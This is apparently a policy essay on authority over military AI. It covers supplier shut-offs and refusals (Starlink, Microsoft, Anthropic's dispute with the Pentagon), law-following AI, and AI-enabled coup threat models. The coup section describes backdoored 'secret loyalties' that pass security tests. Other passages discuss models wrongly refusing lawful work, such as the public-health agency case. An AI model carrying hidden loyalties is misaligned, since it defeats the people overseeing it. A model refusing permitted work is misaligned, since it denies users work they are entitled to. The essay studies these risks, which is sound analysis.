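A new headquarters could make it harder to work out who the designated commander is. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). In June, senators had proposed a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command, to be led by a four-star general (Novelly 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes the bill as permitting, not requiring, the Pentagon to create that command.

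The title does not show whether the command would direct attacks. Central Command runs wars in its region, but Special Operations Command mainly trains and equips forces that regional commanders direct.

Most of the evidence suggests that the new command would be a supplier. Vincent quotes its approved mission to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" with the joint force and industry. The planners' milestones include creating career fields for robotics and asking Congress for acquisition powers like those of a military service. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that the Senate's version would have special testing powers and limited powers to buy equipment.

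But the mission statement also includes "deliver persistent combat power", which could cover operations. The Air & Space Forces Association's *AFA Opposes Proposed Robotic and Autonomous Command* (2026) argues that the Senate's command would complicate the operational use of every service's unmanned systems, as well as their development and purchase.

Its legal basis is uncertain too. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests the defence act may not provide it. As a fallback in the Pentagon's plan, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could presumably use that to give the headquarters some buying and training work, but that alone would not establish who commands the drones in a war.

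Even if a command only supplied drones, the HALO Act would leave unclear who the designated commander is. If that command trains the crews and maintains the drones, and the head of Central Command uses them in an attack, one four-star officer has administrative authority over the weapons and the other has operational authority. Both fit the definition of a designated commander, and the phrase "highest ranking" doesn't settle the matter because they hold the same rank. Deleting "or administrative" from the definition would leave only the officer who directs the attack.

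According to PolicyRisk's summary, the head of the Senate's proposed command would be the main operational tester of robotic and autonomous systems and could also buy prototypes through contracts of up to $20 million each. An officer whose job is to field drones quickly would then help decide whether they were ready. Schiff's bill would instead have the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approve the test plans.

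## Companies that restrict military use: Starlink, Microsoft and Anthropic

The Pentagon's directive and the bills in Congress divide authority among officials, commanders and operators. Companies are outside the chain of command and hold none of this authority, but armed forces increasingly depend on networks and software that companies run or train. SpaceX, Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic have each restricted what a military could do with their products.

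### Four powers of a supplier

The table lists the ways a supplier can restrict a system. They differ mainly in when the restriction takes effect and how much warning a commander gets.

| Power | How it works | When it takes effect | What the military can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell | The company declines a contract or an extension of its service | Before the military depends on the product | Buy elsewhere, do without, or try to compel the company by law |
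| Contractual limits | The customer promises not to use the product for certain purposes | On signing, though nothing physically prevents a breach | Negotiate, comply, or break the promise and risk losing the supplier |
| Limits trained into the model | The company trains an AI model to decline certain tasks | Whenever a user asks for such a task | Test for refusals beforehand, ask for another version or change supplier |
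| Remote shut-off | The company disables a service that it still controls | At any moment, including during a battle | Keep a backup |

Google used the first power in 2018, when it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

Remote shut-off works much like stop authority, except that the person who uses it may know nothing about the operation and has no commander to answer to. A trained limit is closer to an Aegis doctrine statement, because someone decides in advance how the system will respond to a class of cases. A contractual limit does not change how the system behaves, so if a contract forbids using a model to choose targets and an officer asks it to choose one, it will do so unless its training also prevents it.

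### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukrainian forces began using it soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and came to rely on it to connect headquarters, direct artillery and fly drones. SpaceX runs the network and can decide where terminals get a signal. Accounts of what it did in September 2022 often confuse a refusal to extend coverage with a reported order to cut it off.

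Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused to provide Starlink coverage at Sevastopol in Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with sea drones that needed the connection. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said Musk told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Isaacson corrected his account after Musk replied that coverage there had never been active and that SpaceX had deactivated nothing. Musk said that agreeing to provide coverage would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that US sanctions barred the company from serving Crimea without the government's approval.

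According to the corrected account, SpaceX declined to supply a service, but Isaacson also wrote that the Ukrainians had believed coverage already reached Crimea. An undisclosed coverage boundary would have the same effect as a shut-off for a crew steering a drone towards Sevastopol.

In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had told a SpaceX engineer in late September 2022 to cut Starlink service in several areas, including the Kherson region, where Ukraine was pushing Russian troops back. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service. Ukrainian sources said that drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav stalled.

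SpaceX called the report inaccurate without identifying any error, and referred to an earlier statement that it was fully committed to serving Ukraine. The evidence for the order is therefore weaker than the evidence for the refusal, which Musk has confirmed. If Reuters is right, a company executive intervened in the middle of an offensive to halt systems that Ukrainian commanders had activated.

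In June 2023 the Pentagon said it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, but it did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the contract limits SpaceX's ability to cut coverage.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Some of their sources said officers had used the recordings to research bombing targets in Gaza.

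On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some services, including cloud storage and AI, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. An internal review had found evidence for parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft continued to provide Israel with cybersecurity services.

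Microsoft's terms gave it a reason to act, and it could do so because it controlled the cloud, but it learned of the surveillance from journalists. To protect the customer's privacy, its reviewers relied on Microsoft's business records and did not read the stored material. A supplier that promises not to look at a customer's data often cannot tell whether the customer is obeying its terms.

The shut-off probably did not end the surveillance, because Microsoft could not prevent Unit 8200 from finding another host. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article.

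### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

Anthropic makes Claude, an AI model that can analyse documents, write code and carry out tasks through other software. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August, gives the fullest public account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms permitted some intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

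In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible, so an agency could legally collect more about Americans than they intended. Better models could remove the first objection but might make the second more serious, because they can combine more data about more people.

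The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a local radio station. The dispute was therefore mostly about who sets the limits. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other suppliers and that they would never hold "any veto power" over it.

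### The supply-chain-risk designation

At that meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from sensitive systems. He also said he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

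Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he issued formal designations under two laws.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had negotiated with Amodei and wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. His office is one of the three that must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also claimed Anthropic had sought an "approval role" in operational decisions and had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

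The claim about an approval role is serious if true. Michael later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A crew with a minute to decide could not wait for such a call. But the offer concerned uses that the contract prohibited, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations. She also noted that before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the operation in question.

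The government's conduct makes its fear of sabotage harder to believe. By threatening to use the Defense Production Act, it treated Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

According to evidence Anthropic submitted to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on military systems. Anthropic gives the finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. The installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot see what users ask it. Claude Gov includes a monitoring program that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything.

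To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version before the Pentagon approves it for use.

Anthropic had an interest in making these statements. But the Pentagon knows its own networks and had strong reason to dispute the statements, and it offered no evidence against them. Lin wrote that the government had backed away from its claim of backdoor access. The two limits on Claude Gov were therefore contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

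The government then argued that, before delivery, Anthropic could secretly train a future model to follow the company's own moral and policy views. The closest thing to an example came in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggested malice, but the incident shows that limits meant for the public can block an official's legitimate work.

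Testing reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a new model would wrongly refuse one in 10,000 military requests. A test of 5,000 randomly chosen requests would have about a 61 percent chance (0.9999^5,000) of finding no refusals. With 50,000 requests, the chance falls to about 0.7 percent. A refusal tied to a rare situation, such as a particular kind of strike, would be harder to find because the test might never include that situation. However, any company could train such a refusal into its model, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" AI.

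### Two courts and two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under Section 3252 of Title 10, the law behind one of the designations. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, because the department remains free to choose its suppliers.

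The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Anthropic challenged that designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in the military's AI supply during a war.

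On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority saying the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but thought the Pentagon could still reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and the contract allowed.

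This reasoning holds despite the evidence about installed models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an American news report, quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her distinction is useful because a commander can plan around a restriction only if he knows about it. The majority's reading is much broader. Every developer shapes its model's behaviour through training, so many suppliers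 could meet that part of the definition if the Pentagon distrusted them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argued that the ruling had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

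The California judgment was still in effect after the Washington ruling, but it does not cancel the second designation. The government's appeal of Lin's earlier, temporary order had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, while other federal agencies may use it.

Michael has not softened his position. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two in the court record. He also said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses.

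The same article, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the contract talks had collapsed. This is some evidence against the fear that Anthropic would shut off its models during a war, though it does not show what the company would have done if it had been able to.

### Presidential memorandum NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which called for an update to the autonomous weapons directive and set a rule on ending contracts. The memorandum names no company, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that people largely see the contract rule as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

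Section 2(c) tells national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to do any of the following to an AI system on which US personnel depend:

- prevent its use
- disable or degrade it
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The section covers what a company can do, so a supplier with a remote switch would be a problem even if it had never used it. It is unclear whether a company may keep a switch that works only with the government's approval. The memorandum's wording on approval seems to apply only to modifications, but the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies it to disabling and degrading a system as well.

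Section 2(c) fits the other three powers less well. A company that refuses to sell has supplied no system for anyone to depend on. A contractual limit does not physically prevent use, although a company might ask a court to enforce it. The section also requires AI systems to be "steerable", which the White House defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives. An agency could read this as a reason to insist on models whose trained limits it can change.

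The section covers only AI systems. It would apply to a cloud company that could disable an AI program the Pentagon ran on its servers, as Microsoft did to Unit 8200. It would not clearly apply to a satellite network such as Starlink, even though the reported outage in Kherson is the most direct example of the danger.

Section 3(b) of the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. They can end a contract for default, which assigns fault to the company, or for convenience, which does not. The rule also covers subcontractors, which matters because Anthropic reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms. The memorandum does not define a pattern of conduct, so it is unclear whether asking for the same limit in several negotiations would count.

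Agencies may grant waivers of up to one year when they need a company for national security, for example because an operation depends on it or because they need to test its models. The head of the agency must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not specify whether an agency can renew a waiver.

The memorandum's definition of the chain of command includes neither software nor a supplier's executives. Its reference to a "lawful objective" does not resolve Anthropic's objection to surveillance, because Amodei was worried about activities that the law might allow. Section 2(d) likewise prohibits only unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The campaign group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.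 The memorandum gives no one a right to enforce it in court.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. It later published part of the contract and an account of its safeguards. Google's contract is not public. Its terms in the table are less certain because they come from an April 2026 Reuters story that relied on reporting by The Information, a technology news site.

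| Company | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Safeguards on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | Trained in before delivery; no access afterwards |
| OpenAI | The model will not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, in line with existing law | OpenAI runs its own safeguards in the cloud |
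| Google, as reported | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight | Not intended for mass surveillance without such oversight | Google must help adjust filters at the government's request |

OpenAI and Google both accepted use for any lawful purpose. OpenAI's limit on weapons depends largely on the Pentagon's own directive, which does not require a person to approve each shot. If the Pentagon loosened the directive, the contract might allow more. Google's reported wording is closer to an expectation than a prohibition, and its contract reportedly gives the company no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

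OpenAI may nevertheless have more technical control than Anthropic had. A company that runs its safeguards in the cloud could change them while the military is using the model, unless the contract or the network's design prevents it. In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangement "safety theater", but he was criticising a rival that had just taken over his customer. The White House summary mentions that the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026, but it does not give their terms.

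### Elected control and the right to refuse

The main argument for elected control is that decisions about war should be made by people whom voters can remove. Nobody elected Musk, and the Ukrainians had no way to appeal when he judged that an attack on Sevastopol was too likely to escalate the war. Commanders also need to know that their equipment will work, because a battalion that plans an attack around a network can lose soldiers if an executive changes his mind on the day of the attack.

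The best reply is that a company can decline to help without deciding what the government does. The Pentagon could still build autonomous weapons with another supplier's model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it replace Claude. If no supplier is willing and the need is great enough, elected leaders can use an existing law or pass a new one to compel a company to help, and courts can review their actions. This reply is much weaker when the military has no practical alternative, as was true for Ukraine with Starlink in 2022.

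One argument for a supplier's right to refuse is that a developer may know better than a general how often its model makes mistakes. A limit based on that knowledge can protect soldiers as well as civilians. Another argument is conscience, which a German court protected even for a serving officer, Florian Pfaff. A civilian company, unlike him, has taken no oath to obey orders. Laws also change slowly, so a supplier may see a danger before lawmakers act on it.

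Supporters of government control can reply that the company understands its model but lacks the military's knowledge of combat. Suppose the Navy wanted to use Claude to help coordinate its ships' close-in guns. These guns count as autonomous weapons in automatic mode, and some could also fire at crewed aircraft. The Navy's lawyers and Anthropic's might disagree about whether this use was "lethal autonomous warfare". If Anthropic's interpretation prevailed, its lawyers would in effect have limited how the Navy defends its ships.

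This objection is a good reason to write precise contracts, but a poor reason to punish a company for proposing a limit. The argument for elected control is strongest against remote shut-off and hidden limits trained into a model, which can surprise a commander during an operation, and weakest against a refusal to sell or a contractual limit that both sides have accepted. A contract could protect both interests by letting the supplier refuse new kinds of work while requiring it to support the installed system for a fixed period. Six months, the phase-out that Trump set for the Pentagon, might be enough to replace a program that summarises documents, but could be far too short for a communications network that an army depends on.

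## Proposals for military AI that refuses unlawful orders

SpaceX, Microsoft and Anthropic limited military systems from outside the chain of command. Some researchers propose building the limit into the AI, so that it would refuse an unlawful order as a soldier must. Refusing here means that the software does not carry out the order and reports that it has not. The researchers worry about both unlawful strikes and a leader using the armed forces to seize power at home.

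### Why a coup has needed many people

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a president who wanted to become a dictator would need the military, the police and the government bureaucracy, all staffed by people who may decline to take part. At Kafr Qasim, by one count, seven of the eight officers who received the order to shoot did not carry it out. Other workers can resist too, which makes a coup less profitable.

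AI could remove this check. If software flies the drones, reads the intercepted messages and plans the arrests, a leader needs only the few people who control the software. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe three routes to such a takeover in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025):

- A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
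- The leaders of an AI project build in a secret loyalty to themselves. Military robots could then pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.
- A small group keeps for itself AI that far exceeds people at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and uses it to gain power until it can stage a coup.

They conclude that rules on what AI systems may do must replace the protection that soldiers used to provide by refusing unlawful orders. They want developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

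An invented example shows why the number of suppliers matters. Suppose a plot needs 20 army units and fails if five or more refuse. If each unit has a human commander who independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing, the plot fails about 76 percent of the time. If a single AI model with a 30 percent chance of refusing runs all 20 units, every copy gives the same answer, so the plot fails only 30 percent of the time. If four independently built models run five units each, a refusal by any one model stops the plot, and the chance of failure rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent.

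Real suppliers would not be fully independent, because they train their models on similar data and the same government can put pressure on all of them. Using several models also makes it more likely that at least one will wrongly refuse a lawful order. If four models each control a quarter of the force, and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly refusing, there is almost a 4 percent chance that at least a quarter of the force fails to move.

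The argument for military AI that refuses unlawful orders is strongest for armed forces that have automated most of their work. Today's drones still need people to arm, repair and transport them, and those people can refuse. Human refusal has never been a reliable safeguard, and many coups have succeeded because enough soldiers obeyed. But it still has some value, and an army could lose it gradually as it automates one post after another, without anyone deciding to give it up.

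### A system that puts the law before its user

O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", AI agents designed to refuse to break the law even when their user orders it. They are mainly concerned with future agents that could do any computer task as well as a human expert. They contrast this design with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever doing so benefits the user and seems likely to go unpunished. A henchman might still obey most laws most of the time, so its ordinary behaviour would not distinguish it from a law-following AI.

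In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election uses an AI adviser to order a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The agents, which specialise in secret cyber operations, look up his travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge in Michigan, while imitating the coding style of foreign hackers.

The scenario is based on Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 Supreme Court case on presidential immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the order would be unlawful even if the president were immune from prosecution, and that a soldier who received it would have a duty to disobey. A law-following agent would also have to refuse it.

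The idea of refusing unlawful orders is older than AI. Under ordinary agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, an agent has to obey only lawful instructions. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, notes that the proposal was deliberately built on this doctrine.

Under the proposal, a law-following agent would refuse any action that it assessed as a violation of the laws it had to follow. This is a stricter standard than the law sets for soldiers, who must refuse only obviously illegal orders. An AI model can have the whole law of war manual available, but it may have less information than a private about what is happening in front of the weapon.

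Software also has no fear of prison to make it refuse, and its victims may have nobody to sue. In another of O'Keefe and colleagues' examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden, but if an AI system running the prison did the same thing, he might have no legal remedy in a state with strong immunity from lawsuits.

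O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that the government should verify that an AI agent obeys the law even when someone instructs it to break the law. Anyone who wished to deploy an agent in a sensitive government role would first have to demonstrate that it follows the law. They compare this to the rule that generally bars convicted felons from the armed forces. The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons includes a legal review, but its directive on these weapons does not require a test of whether the weapon would refuse an unlawful order.

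O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest ways to enforce the rule after deployment. Government AI agents could refuse to work with any agent that lacked proof that it follows the law, and AI chips could be built to run only certified agents. Under the first proposal, a certified military planning program would not pass a target to an uncertified drone.

### When the law is unclear

Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this assumption is out of date, because language models can read statutes and court decisions directly. They cite LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests on which GPT-4, released in 2023, applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time. The score for recalling the rules themselves was only 59.2 percent. Newer models are much more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.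 A larger problem for weapons is that such tests supply the facts in writing, whereas a drone has to work them out from its sensors.

Even an AI agent that reads the law well needs a way to decide what an unclear law means. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how it should do this but compare two approaches. The agent could act on its own reading, but that reading might be very unorthodox, and many copies acting on it could destabilise the legal system. Or it could predict how a court would rule and act on that prediction. They find the second approach more appealing because courts already have the authority to settle disputes. The agent would have to ignore improper influences on the outcome, such as a bribed judge, hidden evidence or the hope of a presidential pardon.

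Predicting how courts would decide works badly for military questions, because many of the rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. The president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. In the American boat strikes of 2025, whose legality was disputed, a drone whose software had to accept those interpretations would have fired. Without that requirement, it might have refused to take part in a campaign that the president had ordered and his lawyers had cleared. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring such refusals would intrude on the president's authority, but do not answer the question.

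The reported second strike, on survivors of the first, is an easier case because firing on the shipwrecked is clearly illegal. Either approach should lead the software to refuse, provided it recognised that the people were shipwrecked.

Some laws also depend on what a person intended or knew, and it is not obvious how they apply to software. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may not cover acts that become harmful only at the speed or scale of AI. For example, looking up one person's address is harmless, but a program that looks up the address of every member of an opposition party could be preparing mass arrests without yet breaking a law.

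O'Keefe and colleagues think the basic parts of criminal and constitutional law matter most, and they do not want perfect obedience to every law. They think an agent should sometimes be able to act even though the action might turn out to be illegal. How much legal risk it may take is another open question. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they agreed.

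### Anthropic's rule on seizing power

An AI system could also refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even when a takeover is arguably legal. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, states that Claude should refuse such requests even from Anthropic.

A rule about legitimacy covers more than a rule about legality. If a ruling party passed a law postponing elections indefinitely and then ordered the army to clear protesters from the streets, a strictly law-following system might help, while a system with Anthropic's rule might refuse. But people disagree about legitimacy even more than about law, and a company wrote this rule, not a legislature. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law as the standard partly because elected representatives enact it.

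Anthropic's constitution says Claude should give high priority to not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, including Anthropic's decisions to shut it down or replace it. Claude may therefore refuse to help with a task, but it should not resist when people with the proper authority switch it off.

This is a sensible division for a weapon, because a drone that returns to base when it receives an unlawful order is much less dangerous than one that attacks the officer who gave the order. But refusal only delays a determined government, which can retrain the model or buy another. The delay still has some value, because the engineers needed for the retraining could refuse or tell someone. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a government may also push back against a supplier's limits long before any coup. A rule written for a general-purpose model also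 may not carry over to a version trained for military use.

### Refusals in battle

A commander needs to know that a weapon will fire when ordered to. If an air-defense battery's software delays firing to check a legal question while a missile is 30 seconds away, people on the base may die. Software can also refuse wrongly. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude turned down legitimate requests from a US public health agency.

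If unlawful orders are rare, most of the orders that even a fairly accurate system refuses will be lawful. Suppose an army gives its AI systems 100,000 orders in a year, of which ten are unlawful. The systems correctly refuse nine of those ten, but also wrongly refuse 0.5 percent of the lawful orders, or about 500. Officers would soon learn to treat refusals as faults and override them, including the nine correct ones.

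Designers could reduce this problem by limiting refusal to a narrow set of orders, such as those to use force inside the country, against elected officials or against people who have surrendered. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 orders fell into that set, and all ten unlawful ones were among them, the same error rates would produce about five wrongful refusals and nine correct ones. A missile defence crew would hardly ever encounter a refusal. However, the system would carry out any unlawful order outside the set.

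Human soldiers are not perfectly reliable either, and armies accept that they may refuse orders. The difference is that a commander can argue with a soldier, and one soldier's mistaken refusal does not usually spread to every other unit within seconds.

### Orders based on false facts

Whether a system refuses an order depends on the information it receives. An enemy could paint medical symbols on ammunition trucks so that a drone would not attack them. A plotter could make an order to attack a crowd outside parliament look lawful by entering the crowd in the database as an armed enemy unit.

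People can be misled in the same way. In the prison example, the forged note leads the staff to withhold the medicine, although they might have refused a direct order to blind a prisoner. On the Vincennes, a false report of a descending fighter helped persuade a chain of people to fire on an airliner.

Designers can make the software harder to deceive by requiring information from separate sources and recording who entered it. They can also have it refuse to use force inside the country unless someone outside the unit confirms the facts. But a deception that works on one copy of a model will probably work on all of them, whereas a thousand soldiers in front of parliament would see for themselves that a crowd there was unarmed.

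### Who controls the rules

If thousands of weapons follow one interpretation of the law, whoever decides that interpretation gains great power. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a single district judge whose ruling changes the behaviour of every law-following system in the country. They suggest that such disputes first go to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi argues that it is too early for Anthropic to make its constitution hard to amend, because the company will need to correct it as circumstances change. That is reasonable for a first attempt at such a document, but if a few employees can easily rewrite a weapon's refusal rules, the rules are weak protection against those employees or anyone who can pressure them. A government could require several bodies to approve any change to the rules,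 but correcting a rule that wrongly blocked lawful fire would then take longer.

A military AI that refuses an illegal order is enforcing laws made by elected legislators, although elected leaders may object that it takes decisions away from them. Similarly, a soldier who refuses to assassinate a president's opponent is not taking power from voters. This reasoning works well for obvious crimes but much less well for disputed questions such as the boat strikes, where a refusal would replace the judgment of elected officials with that of whoever trained the model. Those who want elected officials to keep control therefore have reason to prefer a short list of clear prohibitions to a general instruction to obey the law.

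Another option is to keep AI out of the jobs where refusal matters most. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position but give three reasons to doubt this option: AI could make government work better, officials may need trusted AI to monitor other AI, and foreign rivals might adopt it anyway. The last reason is fairly strong for missile defence and cyber operations. It is much weaker for riot police or a presidential guard, because keeping people in those posts would not cause a country to lose a war.

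### Refusal by the machine or by a person

The alternative to a machine that refuses is a person who must confirm each use of force. The two catch different failures.

| Failure | AI that can refuse | Person who must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| An obviously unlawful order, with true facts | Catches it if the refusal rules cover it | Catches it if willing to disobey |
| The person at the console is part of the plot | Can still refuse | Does not catch it |
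| Someone has secretly changed the model | Does not catch it | Can catch it if the result looks wrong |
| The software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile | Usually misses it, because the order seems lawful | Can catch it with separate evidence and enough time |
| Hundreds of targets arrive within minutes | Can check them all against its rules | Can check only a few |
| The refusal rule itself has a gap | Fails in every copy | May notice, and people may differ |

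Having both an AI and a person check orders can give more protection than either alone. Suppose the AI misses 10 percent of unlawful orders and the person misses 30 percent. If their mistakes were independent, only 3 percent of unlawful orders would get past both. But if the person saw only the AI's summary, one false label could mislead them both. In the worst case, every order the AI missed would also deceive the person, and 10 percent would get through, the same as with the AI alone.

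A proposal must also specify what happens after the AI refuses. If the commander who gave the order can override the refusal alone, the refusal does not protect anyone from that commander. If nobody can override it, a mistaken refusal may lead to deaths. Giving the override to an officer outside the commander's unit would avoid both problems when there are hours to decide, but a battery under attack could not wait for that officer's decision.

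## A worked permission scheme for an AI-equipped air-defence unit

The power to override a refusal is one of several permissions a unit must assign, and each affects the others. An invented air base can show how they might fit together. The base has a radar, cameras and 24 interceptor drones, which destroy attacking drones by ramming them. An AI program combines the radar and camera data, labels each aircraft and proposes which ones to attack. Two operators run the system on each shift under a unit commander, who reports to a regional commander at a headquarters 200 kilometres away. A maintainer repairs the equipment, and the company that supplied the AI program writes its updates.

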